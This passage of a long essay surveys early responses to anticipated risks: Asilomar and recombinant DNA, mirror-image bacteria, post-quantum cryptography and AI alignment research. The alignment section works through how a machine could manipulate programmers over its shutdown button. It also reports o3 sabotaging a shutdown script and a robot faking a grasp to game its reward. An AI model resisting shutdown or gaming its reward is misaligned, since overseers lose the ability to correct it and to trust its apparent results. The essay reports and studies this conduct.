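The accidents the biologists feared did not happen. By 2004, according to Berg, scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. Strict rules can't be the whole explanation, because there was still no documented harm after the NIH relaxed them. Grace concludes that the dangers were close to non-existent. One reason is that bacteria take up foreign DNA in nature all the time. Another is that laboratory changes usually leave an organism less fit to survive outside the lab. Bernard Davis, a bacterial physiologist at Harvard, had made a similar argument to Berg in 1974. Experts still disagree about whether the other scientists should have listened to him.

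Church gave the example of researchers who added a gene to the mousepox virus, expecting to make it less harmful, and instead made it deadlier. But he thought an accidental disaster very unlikely, because someone would have to create a dangerous organism, release it, and happen to make it able to survive.

The hazard was so small that the good safety record does not show that the safeguards worked. The number of escapes is also unknown. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, noted that no programme checked whether the organisms had infected laboratory workers.

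Grace argues that moderate precautions may not be enough. Suppose organisms escape about once a month, and better procedures halve the chance. If the organism causes a brief stomach ache, the procedures prevent half the harm. If a single escape would destroy civilisation, they only delay the disaster by about a month. The Asilomar rules would therefore have been more useful against a nuisance than against the worst dangers people imagined. Their clearest benefit was that they forced biochemists to learn how to handle germs, which mattered because natural germs were already more dangerous than the recombinant ones.

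The case also provides little evidence about long-range foresight. Grace applied Berger's criteria for efforts that look unlikely to succeed and found that the risk was fairly new and complicated, with little feedback, but that the scientists were not acting early. They were worried about experiments that people could already do. Baltimore did not know of anyone who had predicted the new method. Once it appeared, biologists reacted quickly, partly because some of them had already been discussing genetic engineering. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes Berg and about 80 others arguing about the hazards until midnight at a summer school in Sicily in 1971.

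### Watson, Krimsky and the topics left out

Watson signed the letter calling for the moratorium but opposed regulation by the time of the conference. He, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg voted against the final statement. Cohen later said that people who disagreed had been afraid to speak. In 1979 Watson wrote of the diseases that recombinant DNA might cause: "I would not spend a penny trying to see if they exist". He thought scientists should carry on until they met serious trouble, even at the risk of a catastrophe, much as LeCun later recommended learning by building. Watson was right that the hazard was small, but he opposed funding the research that could have tested his view.

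Krimsky made the opposite complaint, that Asilomar had considered too little. The organisers excluded deliberate misuse and the genetic engineering of people, and he thought they had also neglected commercial applications. Most of the scientists they invited worked in fields that stood to gain from the research. They invited few public health experts and nobody to represent environmental interests. Berg and Baltimore believed the meeting succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. All three may be right, because a narrower agenda makes agreement easier but leaves out more dangers.

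The most serious omission turned out to be misuse. After Asilomar, Baltimore wrote to Fred Iklé, who had proposed locks for nuclear weapons in 1958 and now worked at the government's arms control agency. Baltimore warned that recombinant DNA might make biological warfare worse, and asked whether the treaty banning biological weapons covered such work. When the Soviet Union fell, it emerged that Soviet scientists had used the technique in their weapons programme, which laboratory rules for well-meaning scientists could not have prevented.

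In a passage that Peterson reprints, the historian Susan Wright argues that the NIH dismantled the controls after about five years without adequate knowledge of the hazards. Later experience suggests that the NIH was right about the risk, though it does not show that officials had good enough evidence when they decided.

### Mirror-image bacteria

In February 2025 about 300 people returned to Asilomar to mark the conference's 50th anniversary. This time the agenda included biological weapons and organisms designed for use outside the laboratory. The participants also discussed a new warning about something that nobody had yet made. Luis Campos, a historian who helped to organise the anniversary meeting, has called the original conference "incredibly messy and human".

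Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of hands. Living things build proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and their DNA twists to the right. Chemists can make the opposite forms, which can be useful in medicine because the body's enzymes have trouble breaking them down. For example, etelcalcetide, a drug for dialysis patients, consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would be a whole cell made of these reversed molecules.

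The same resistance could make a mirror bacterium very dangerous. Immune systems and the viruses that kill bacteria both recognise their targets largely by the shapes of their molecules. Both might fail against reversed shapes, and most antibiotics would probably fail too. The bacterium would find fewer nutrients it could use, but if it could live on them, it might infect people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

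Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, describes how biologists came to take the danger of mirror life seriously. Chemists at Purdue University mentioned it briefly in 1992, after another team made the first mirror-image protein, but few people followed it up. In 2019 a meeting of about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists, with no immunologist present, recommended that the US National Science Foundation fund work towards mirror bacteria. Around the same time Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, began to study the risks. In 2022 he told David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, about his worries, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman consulted other specialists, and none could reassure him. A larger group, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared a grant to explore the technology, then tried to disprove the danger and failed.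 The group published its warning in *Science* in December 2024 with a 299-page technical report.

They estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, and Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* reports that most experts expect it to take one to three decades. Minnesota researchers then made progress in 2026, when they used non-living chemicals to assemble a cell that could copy its genome and divide for a few generations. The cell was made of ordinary rather than mirror molecules, but it combined several abilities that a mirror cell would need.

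### Who has agreed to refrain, and who objects

Most of the people who might have built a mirror bacterium seem to have stopped trying. An article from Think Global Health reports that, as far as its authors know, all research with that goal has halted. However, Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises a RAND report that found some laboratories had stated the goal of building a mirror cell. Both accounts can be true if those laboratories have since dropped the plan.

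Funders have joined in, as they did in the 1970s. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large philanthropies have said they will not fund research leading to a mirror microorganism. In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) banned federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms, classing it as dangerous research that makes biological agents more harmful. Researchers who fail to recognise and report banned work can lose access to federal life-science funding for up to five years. In most cases the ban does not cover purely computational design, and stopping privately funded work would need further legislation. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a worldwide moratorium, but The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that no globally binding prohibition exists.

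Some scientists think the alarm is exaggerated. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, told Scientific American (*Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*) that a mirror bacterium would compete badly with natural ones and survive poorly. Others note that some sugars on natural germs already come in both mirror-image forms, and that the immune system recognises both. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, thinks mirror organisms are far beyond present science and opposes a broad moratorium on early research.

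The dispute is about ribosomes, the parts of a cell that assemble proteins. Adamala would stop before anyone makes a mirror ribosome, because she thinks the remaining steps to a living cell would be fairly straightforward. Zhu wants to build mirror ribosomes because they could produce medicines more efficiently than chemists can. Giving up mirror ribosomes is a better test of researchers' willingness to refrain than giving up mirror bacteria, because researchers might lose a valuable manufacturing method. Mirror bacteria have few uses that mirror molecules do not.

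Asilomar's approach of starting with strict rules and relaxing them with experience is poorly suited to mirror bacteria. Nobody can fully test how a mirror bacterium would behave without making one, and RAND's *Mirror Life* argues that once a viable organism exists, the knowledge needed to reproduce it could spread too quickly to contain. A weakened version might not be safe either. Esvelt expects that if the first mirror bacterium were too fragile to survive outside the lab, others could easily engineer a tougher one. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who helped to write the warning, can imagine a drug company promising that its mirror organisms were safely contained, but the history of the disabled E. coli is a reason to doubt such a promise.

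Berg wrote in 2001 that the Asilomar model would no longer work as well, because biologists' disputes had become entangled with commercial interests and religious and ethical conflicts. The mirror-life warning avoids some of these difficulties because, as in 1974, it came from the scientists doing the work, before anyone had a product to defend. That advantage may not last if mirror ribosomes become profitable.

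Asilomar gives the anticipation doubt some support because the scientists misjudged the hazard, but it does not test foresight over decades. The mirror-life warning does, but the result is not yet known. Asilomar counts against the application doubt, since laboratories could adopt the precautions at modest cost. It counts strongly against the adoption doubt, although researchers and companies had unusually good reasons to comply. The early response to mirror life also counts against that doubt. The performance doubt is largely untested because the feared organisms never appeared, but it has some support because disabled bacteria survived on the remains of other bacteria.

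## Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers

Cryptographers, who design codes, have also spent decades preparing for large quantum computers, which nobody has built. Such a computer could break most of the encryption that protects banking, email and government secrets. Cryptographers have a mathematical proof of what it could do, whereas biologists can only estimate how a mirror bacterium would behave.

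### A danger that follows from a theorem

Symmetric encryption, the older kind, uses the same key to scramble and unscramble a message, so two people must share a secret key first. Public-key encryption, invented in the 1970s, removes that need. Each person has two linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read it. Browsers use public-key methods to agree on a secret key with a website they have never contacted, then switch to faster symmetric encryption. With digital signatures, the owner signs with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one.

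Public-key cryptography depends on calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. In RSA, one of the most common systems, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who recovers the primes can work out the private key. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer factor the result in a practical time. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which needs shorter keys, relies on a different mathematical problem.

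In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, found a fast way to solve both puzzles on a quantum computer. His algorithm works by finding the length of a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, the pattern can come from dividing powers of 2 (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on) by 15. The remainders are 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1, repeating every four steps. Raising 2 to half that length gives 2², or 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. For the numbers used in RSA, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1, and Shor showed how to use these combinations to find the pattern's length in a manageable number of steps.

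Shor's result holds for any machine that follows the rules of quantum computing, whether its qubits are superconducting circuits or single atoms. Cryptographers therefore didn't need to know anything about the hardware to know which systems would fail. They also knew which systems they could keep, and MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* explains that the transition leaves approved symmetric methods of sufficient strength in place. This fits Sandberg's view that dangers are easier to foresee when they follow from a technology's defining feature.

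The theorem did not establish, however, when or whether anyone would build a big enough machine, and nobody has yet. Cloudflare, which carries much of the world's web traffic, reported in its review *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) that the largest number a quantum computer had factored without cheating was 15.

### Key exchange with noisy equations

The leading replacements for RSA and elliptic curves use lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Research on them began in 1996, two years after Shor's discovery, as the security expert Bruce Schneier recounts in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024). ML-KEM, the main standard for agreeing on a key, hides a secret in equations with small errors added.

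A version with small numbers shows how this works. Suppose Bob wants to send Alice one secret bit, a 0 or a 1. They publicly agree on a square of four numbers, with 37 and 82 in the top row and 64 and 15 in the bottom row. They keep only the last two digits of every sum, so 320 becomes 20.

1. Alice picks two small secret numbers, 2 and 3. Using the rows, she calculates 37×2 + 82×3 = 320 and 64×2 + 15×3 = 173, which become 20 and 73. She adds small errors of +1 and −1 and publishes 21 and 72.
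2. Bob picks the secret numbers 1 and 2. Using the columns, he calculates 37×1 + 64×2 = 165 and 82×1 + 15×2 = 112, which become 65 and 12. He adds errors of −1 and +1 and publishes 64 and 13.
3. Bob combines Alice's published numbers with his own secrets: 21×1 + 72×2 = 165, which becomes 65. He adds an error of 1 to get 66. To send a 0, he would publish 66. To send a 1, he adds 50 and publishes 16.
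4. Alice combines Bob's first two published numbers with her secrets: 64×2 + 13×3 = 167, which becomes 67. She subtracts this from 16 and gets −51, or 49 after adding 100. That is close to 50, so she knows that Bob sent a 1. If he had published 66, she would have got −1, which is close to 0.

The method works because Alice and Bob calculate almost the same number in different ways. The errors make their answers differ slightly, but not by enough to confuse 0 with 50.

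An eavesdropper sees the square and everything Alice and Bob publish. School algebra would reveal Alice's secrets as 2 and 3 if there were no errors, but the errors make it give 73 and 60 instead. Many combinations of secrets and errors fit the published numbers, and the eavesdropper has to find the one in which both secrets and both errors are small. The possible solutions form a lattice in four dimensions, one for each secret and each error, and the correct solution is the point closest to zero.

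In this example, anyone could find that point by trial and error. But the most common version of ML-KEM has 768 secret numbers, and no known method can find them in a practical time, even with a quantum computer. This version also uses remainders after division by 3,329 instead of 100, and sends 256 bits at once to make a key. To save space and time, its designers filled the square with numbers that follow a regular pattern, which makes the lattice "structured". They accepted the risk that an attacker might find a way to exploit the pattern.

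### The public competition

In December 2016 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets encryption standards for the American government, invited cryptographers anywhere to design the replacements, publish their designs and attack one another's. Teams submitted 82 algorithms in 2017, according to Cloudflare's *NIST’s first post-quantum standards* (2024). NIST kept 26 for a second round in January 2019 and 15 for a third in July 2020. In July 2022 it chose four to standardise and held others back for further study. According to its *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, NIST finished the first three standards on 13 August 2024, almost eight years after the call for designs and 30 years after Shor's algorithm.

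| Algorithm | Purpose | Mathematical basis | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM | Agreeing on a key | Structured lattice | Standard since August 2024 |
| ML-DSA | Signatures | Structured lattice | Standard since August 2024 |
| SLH-DSA | Signatures | Hash functions, which turn data into short fingerprints | Standard since August 2024 |
| FN-DSA (Falcon) | Signatures | Structured lattice | Chosen in 2022, standard in development |
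| HQC | Agreeing on a key | Error-correcting codes | Chosen in March 2025, standard in development |

HQC is a backup in case someone finds a flaw in lattice-based encryption. NIST is also looking for more signature methods. *Status Report on the Second Round* (Moody, Alagic and colleagues, 2026) lists nine candidates that NIST advanced in May 2026.

### Rainbow and SIKE

Two candidates failed at a late stage. One was Rainbow, a signature method that relied on quadratic equations with many unknowns and was one of three signature finalists. In February 2022 Ward Beullens, a cryptographer at IBM, showed that he could recover a private key for Rainbow's lowest security setting in an average of 53 hours on a laptop.

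SIKE, a method for agreeing on keys, relied on maps between elliptic curves. NIST kept it in the competition on 5 July 2022. Before the end of the month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven had broken its lowest security setting in about an hour, using a single core of an ordinary processor. The highest setting took about 21 hours. Their attack used a theorem from 1997 to exploit extra information about the maps that SIKE's users had to exchange. The general problem of finding such maps is still hard, and SQIsign, one of the nine signature candidates of 2026, relies on its difficulty.

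These breaks look more like successful testing than failed safeguards. Neither method was a standard, and researchers found the flaws without a quantum computer, long before anyone could use one to attack encryption. Cryptographers could discover these weaknesses early because a defence that resists quantum computers must also resist ordinary ones. Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE on real web traffic in 2019, but they had combined it with conventional encryption, so breaking SIKE was not enough to read the traffic.

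The breaks are still a reason to be cautious about the schemes that remain unbroken. The method behind SIKE had been public for 11 years when the scheme was broken, and the attack relied partly on an even older theorem. Withstanding many attacks is good evidence that a scheme is secure, but not proof. Researchers have studied lattices for longer, but *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* notes that they have done much less work on quantum attacks than on attacks using ordinary computers.

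### Attacks found by AI in 2026

Researchers now also use AI models to search for flaws. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack on HAWK, one of the nine signature candidates. According to the security company Keyfactor, the attack effectively halved HAWK's secret key, and HAWK's team withdrew it from the competition. If breaking a key takes 2¹²⁸ steps, breaking one half as long takes 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion times fewer. The attack did not affect the finished standards. The cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that HAWK was only a proposal and relied on a lattice problem of its own.

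Human researchers had also alarmed users of lattice-based cryptography. In April 2024, four months before the standards were final, Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University posted a quantum attack on the central lattice problem, but others soon found an error that he could not repair. In July 2026 Daniel Simon, whose early work helped inspire Shor's algorithm, posted a draft of another quantum attack. About two weeks later, three researchers proved that his approach could not produce an efficient attack.

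On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a result that did hold up. One of its unreleased Claude models had found a quantum algorithm for some of the structured lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and AI models had written computer-checkable proofs. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* describes the algorithm as quasi-polynomial, which means the number of steps it needs grows much more slowly than exponentially as the problem gets bigger.

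The result does not break the new standards. The computation the new algorithm needs grows slowly with problem size, but it starts out so large that, at the sizes people actually use, the algorithm is much slower than older attacks, which are themselves impractical. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that, according to researchers, the algorithm would need at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ qubits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

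The attack weakens the case for relying on structured lattices for many decades. Lengthening ML-KEM's keys in certain ways would increase its resistance to quantum attack much more slowly than designers had believed. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, called the attack's scale "galactic" but expects improvements to the attack soon, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. The practical risk depends on whether any improvement can reduce the computation needed at real key sizes. Anthropic's other three papers increased its confidence in unstructured lattices, which lack the regular pattern of structured ones.

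Some cryptographers had warned about that pattern. Daniel Bernstein's cr.yp.to blog (2026) gave the example of a famous encryption system from 2009 that is vulnerable to a fast quantum attack when used with the standard pattern. ML-KEM also uses this pattern, but the attack does not carry over to it. Bernstein helped design competing methods, so he had a reason to look for faults in this one, but the November result makes his concern harder to dismiss.

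Three of the five algorithms NIST has chosen use structured lattices, so a single discovery could weaken all three. The review group proposes combining two methods with different mathematical foundations, so that an attacker has to break both. NIST compares this to putting two padlocks on one door. The group also wants systems in which engineers can quickly replace any algorithm that fails, much as Collingridge advised people to make choices they could easily undo.

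Delaying the move away from older encryption systems would be more dangerous than the new attack, because those systems "can be broken with far fewer quantum resources", according to a warning from the group quoted in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). The older systems may also have another weakness. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of sensitive government networks to speed up their move to its recommended standards, after AI companies had privately reported unknown weaknesses in current encryption. According to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, an American official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published. The government has not identified that discovery, but the NSA and two other agencies said recent AI advances posed no immediate and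 widespread threat.

### How big a machine?

Estimates of how large a quantum computer must be to break today's encryption have fallen quickly. Qubits make frequent errors, so engineers combine many physical qubits into one reliable "logical" qubit. Experts used to think that breaking RSA with a standard 2,048-bit key would take about 20 million superconducting qubits. Cloudflare's *2025년 포스트 퀀텀 인터넷의 현황* (2025) explains that Google researcher Craig Gidney cut this estimate to under a million in 2025 by improving the software.

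In March 2026 the company Oratomic estimated that about 10,000 neutral-atom qubits could break P-256, a widely used elliptic-curve system. The figure is so low because each logical qubit would need only three or four physical qubits, compared with about 1,000 on noisy superconducting machines, according to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* (2026). The Oratomic and Gidney estimates differ partly because they concern different targets as well as different hardware.

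The same week, Google announced a much better quantum algorithm for attacking elliptic curves but kept the details secret. It published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that Google has the algorithm without revealing it. Szilárd's colleagues in 1939 had no such way to claim credit for a secret result. Oratomic also left out some crucial details. These omissions may make it harder for outsiders to tell how close the danger is. Cloudflare (2026) thinks Google's new priorities suggest concern about an attack as early as 2030, and reports that a senior IBM technologist cannot rule out attacks on valuable targets in 2029.

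### Who has switched

Ordinary web users have switched quickly, mostly without knowing it. Cloudflare turned on quantum-resistant key exchange for the websites it serves in 2022, before the standards were final. The new encryption protected over 35% of Cloudflare's human traffic in early 2025 and more than half by October. Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears* puts the latest figure for browser connections at 73%. But those connections run only between the visitor and Cloudflare. Only 18% of the servers behind Cloudflare, where the websites are stored, support the new encryption.

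Large organisations are much slower. DigiCert (2026), a company that sells digital certificates, commissioned a survey of 1,001 technology managers in the United States, Britain and Australia. Although 87% said their organisations were planning, testing or introducing quantum-resistant encryption, only 7% had it on most of their certificates, two percentage points more than a year earlier. Retailers were the least prepared. The gap between plans and results is too large to attribute to DigiCert's financial interest in customers upgrading. Aviation, healthcare and industrial control are also slow to change, partly because some equipment is hard to update.

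The new methods send more data than elliptic-curve ones, but Patton and Schwabe (2025), in *Prepping for post-quantum*, write that lattice calculations are often as fast and sometimes faster. Agreeing on a key takes 2,272 bytes, compared with 64 for a modern elliptic-curve method. Signatures are a bigger problem because one secure connection can require several of them. A common elliptic-curve signature takes 64 bytes, and the smallest version of ML-DSA takes 2,420. Cloudflare plans to use a more compact kind of certificate from 2027, two years earlier than it had intended.

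An American executive order of June 2026 requires the most important federal systems to use quantum-resistant key exchange by the end of 2030 and quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031, and the target for other federal systems is 2035. Britain wants its high-priority systems to switch by 2031 and everything else by 2035. NIST says that earlier changes of encryption took 10 to 20 years from standard to full use. At that pace, counting from August 2024, the transition would finish between 2034 and 2044, so even the 2035 target assumes a fast transition. In October 2026 Congress's audit office found that federal agencies had not prepared adequately, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026). On 3 December NIST said it would retire the old methods sooner than planned, but gave no new dates.

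Any deadline for replacing the old encryption is too late for some data, because spies can copy encrypted traffic today and keep it until they have a machine that can read it. Adversaries are already doing this, according to an NSA news release quoted in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. A file sent with the old encryption in 2026 that must stay secret for ten years is safe only if no adversary can break that encryption before 2036. Upgrading the sender's system in 2030 will not protect a copy made before then. Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer at the US Department of Energy, called the 2031 deadline "too late. Way too late" in FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*.

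### A safeguard that needs no help from the developers

The people at risk from quantum computers install this encryption on their own systems, so a company that builds the computers can't block it the way one laboratory's refusal defeated Szilárd's plan in 1939. They don't have to persuade the company to slow down, redesign its machine or admit that there is a danger. Google builds quantum computers and also runs a popular browser, so it has reasons to protect its users from its own technology.

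The arrangement also lets a few companies protect millions of people. When a browser maker and Cloudflare both turn on the new key exchange, their users don't have to do anything. In contrast, nuclear weapons engineers had to persuade each armed service in turn, and sometimes waited years for money to retrofit one type of bomb.

The people who pay for an upgrade are not always the ones harmed without it, though. A hospital that keeps its old encryption, for example, exposes its patients' records. Both ends of a connection must also support the new method, so a bank that upgrades gains little if its suppliers do not. Copying a company's data also causes no visible accident that would alert the company.

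AI Impacts' survey of early action listed Open Quantum Safe, an open-source project for quantum-resistant encryption, among its six promising cases. The wider effort to replace public-key encryption is strong evidence against the anticipation doubt, because Shor's algorithm revealed the threat decades ahead and mathematics from the 1990s led to the 2024 standards. It is also mostly evidence against the application doubt, since the new methods are fast and their larger messages are tolerable, although older equipment is hard to retrofit. Adoption by browsers and large internet companies counts against the adoption doubt, while the record of governments and other businesses gives it some support. The failures of Rainbow, SIKE and HAWK give some support to the performance doubt, but they came before anyone relied on these methods alone. The finished standards have withstood every known attack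 but have not been tested against a real quantum computer.

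## AI alignment research before and after large language models

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals that its developers or users intend. In 2014, the people working on it to make advanced AI safe did not know what kind of machine to prepare for. They also had no theorem about what that machine would do, unlike cryptographers preparing for quantum computers, who could start from one.

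Mathematicians in one early research programme tried to work out the theory of a trustworthy machine before anyone could build one. The institute that employed them now says its efforts failed. Researchers in another early programme trained AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' behaviour. Companies later used this method in most chatbots, which run on large language models (AI systems that learn by predicting text).

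### The mathematical agenda of 2014

In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. According to MIRI (2024), they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment in about 2003.

MIRI released its research agenda in December 2014 with six supporting papers, listed in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) assumed that AI would eventually exceed human reasoning, perhaps in ten years, perhaps in a hundred. They expected such a system to act as an agent with goals, which would give it reasons to acquire resources, since these help with almost any goal, and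 to resist anyone who tried to change it. With no working design to study, they chose problems they thought almost any sufficiently advanced system would raise.

Soares and Fallenstein wanted theory to come before practice, and their example was computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a machine could play by searching a tree of possible moves and replies. The full search would take far too long, but it gave programmers a clear idea of what their shortcuts had to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein hoped to find a similar description of general intelligence. They accepted that their work might turn out to be irrelevant, but thought that making no preparations was riskier.

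A commenter on the forum post *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before the machines existed. In the commenter's experience, even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable for thinking about safety.

### The shutdown problem

One of the agenda's problems was how to build a machine that lets people correct it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studied the simple case of a machine with a shutdown button. The machine tries to maximise a score, earning points for its work if nobody presses the button and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. The designers have to decide how large that reward should be.

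Suppose a day's work is worth 10 points and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. The machine could give up one point's worth of work to talk them out of it, which would cut the chance to 10%. Or it could use the same effort to alarm them, which would raise the chance to 90%. The table shows the machine's average score for each choice.

| Reward for shutting down | Just work | Talk them out of it | Alarm them |
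|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |

With no reward for shutting down, the machine does best by talking the programmers out of switching it off (0.9 × 9 = 8.1). With a reward of 20, it does best by alarming them into switching it off, and Soares and colleagues point out that it might do deliberate harm to get that result. It does best by working normally when the reward for shutting down matches the reward for working.

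Giving a machine the same reward whether or not its shutdown button is pressed makes it indifferent to the button, but gives it no reason to repair a broken button or to put one in any new machine it builds. Soares and colleagues wanted a machine that would do both, and they knew of no solution that met all their requirements.

Researchers have kept working on the shutdown problem. *The Off-Switch Game* models it as a game between a person and a robot that can disable its own off switch. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving AI the goal of being shut down, and argues that the danger of it manipulating people into shutting it down is not so serious.

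A mild form of the behaviour has since appeared. In May 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 trials, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. The 2015 theorems did not provide a remedy, because they describe a machine that maximises a score its designers wrote down, whereas developers shape a language model through training and can't directly see what goals, if any, it has acquired.

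### MIRI's verdict on its own work

The institute changed direction several times. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced that about half its research time would go to a second agenda, on machine learning. In 2017 it began a mostly unpublished search for new foundations for AI that would not rely on the usual training methods. Nate Soares, then its director, wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the 2017 search had "largely failed". He did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory, but he thought the work was moving too slowly for the time left.

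By the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) had concluded that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". In its current account of its history, MIRI writes that "our efforts failed to prevent the current emergency" and calls for AI development to stop until someone has solved the alignment problem.

These judgements are about whether the research came in time, and the mathematics could still be sound. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee defended the early work as a "slam dunk at the time" and said many of its ideas had become basic to how people discuss AI agents. A reader of the 2024 strategy update estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to the problem, so their lack of success was weak evidence that nobody could solve it. Both points are reasonable, but developers have to build a safeguard into the technology for it to work,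 and the leading AI companies did not build their models on MIRI's theory.

### Teaching a machine by comparison

The second programme began with a practical difficulty. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for doing well, but nobody knows how to write a rule that rewards a robot for scrambling an egg properly. Simple rules often reward something slightly different from what people want. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used the fact that people can often recognise good behaviour even when they can't define or demonstrate it. The team came from OpenAI and DeepMind, two of the leading AI companies, and its method had four steps:

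1. The system attempts a task, such as playing a video game or moving a simulated robot.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A second program, called the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each moment of behaviour a score.
4. The system trains to get the highest score it can from the reward model, and its new behaviour supplies more clips to compare.

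To predict a choice between clips A and B, the reward model adds up its scores for each clip. If the totals are R_A and R_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred) = e^(R_A) ÷ (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B)),

where e is about 2.718. With totals of 2 and 1, this gives 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Only the gap between the totals matters, so 12 and 11 would also give 73%. Chess ratings work in a similar way, because the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other. If people keep choosing B, training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which brings the 73% down to about 71%.

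The reward model saves people much time. A system may need thousands of hours of practice, more than anyone could watch, but in these experiments people judged less than 1% of the behaviour. Each comparison took three to five seconds, and the team used 700 for a simulated robot, which took less than an hour in total. About an hour of feedback was also enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

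Christiano and colleagues already knew that a system could exploit mistakes in the reward model, and they found that continuing to collect new comparisons during training helped. In its announcement of the work, OpenAI described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

### From backflips to chatbots

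*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) developed the idea into a broader plan for building systems that follow their users' intentions, and cited MIRI's agenda. OpenAI researchers also used the method to train language models to write summaries, then applied it to GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. GPT-3 could write fluently but often did not do what people asked, because it had learned only to continue text.

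*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT with the help of 40 contractors. The researchers first trained GPT-3 on examples of good answers that the contractors had written. The contractors then ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model. Finally, they trained the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

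People preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred a 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. On tasks where an answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It showed no significant improvement on tests of social bias. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that the model had learned the preferences of a particular group of contractors and researchers rather than "human values" in general.

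OpenAI used much the same method to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022, and its competitors adopted the method too. Researchers later found ways to skip the reward model. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes one of these, direct preference optimization, a 2023 method that trains the language model directly on people's choices.

### Why one programme carried over

The 2017 method works on any system that developers can train and whose outputs people can compare, whether those are clips of a backflip or paragraphs of advice. Researchers therefore didn't need to predict large language models to design a method that suited them. MIRI's researchers also tried to avoid depending on a particular design, and some of the problems they described did appear. But their solutions would have required developers to build AI from principles they understood, and developers found it easier to train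 enormous networks that nobody fully understands.

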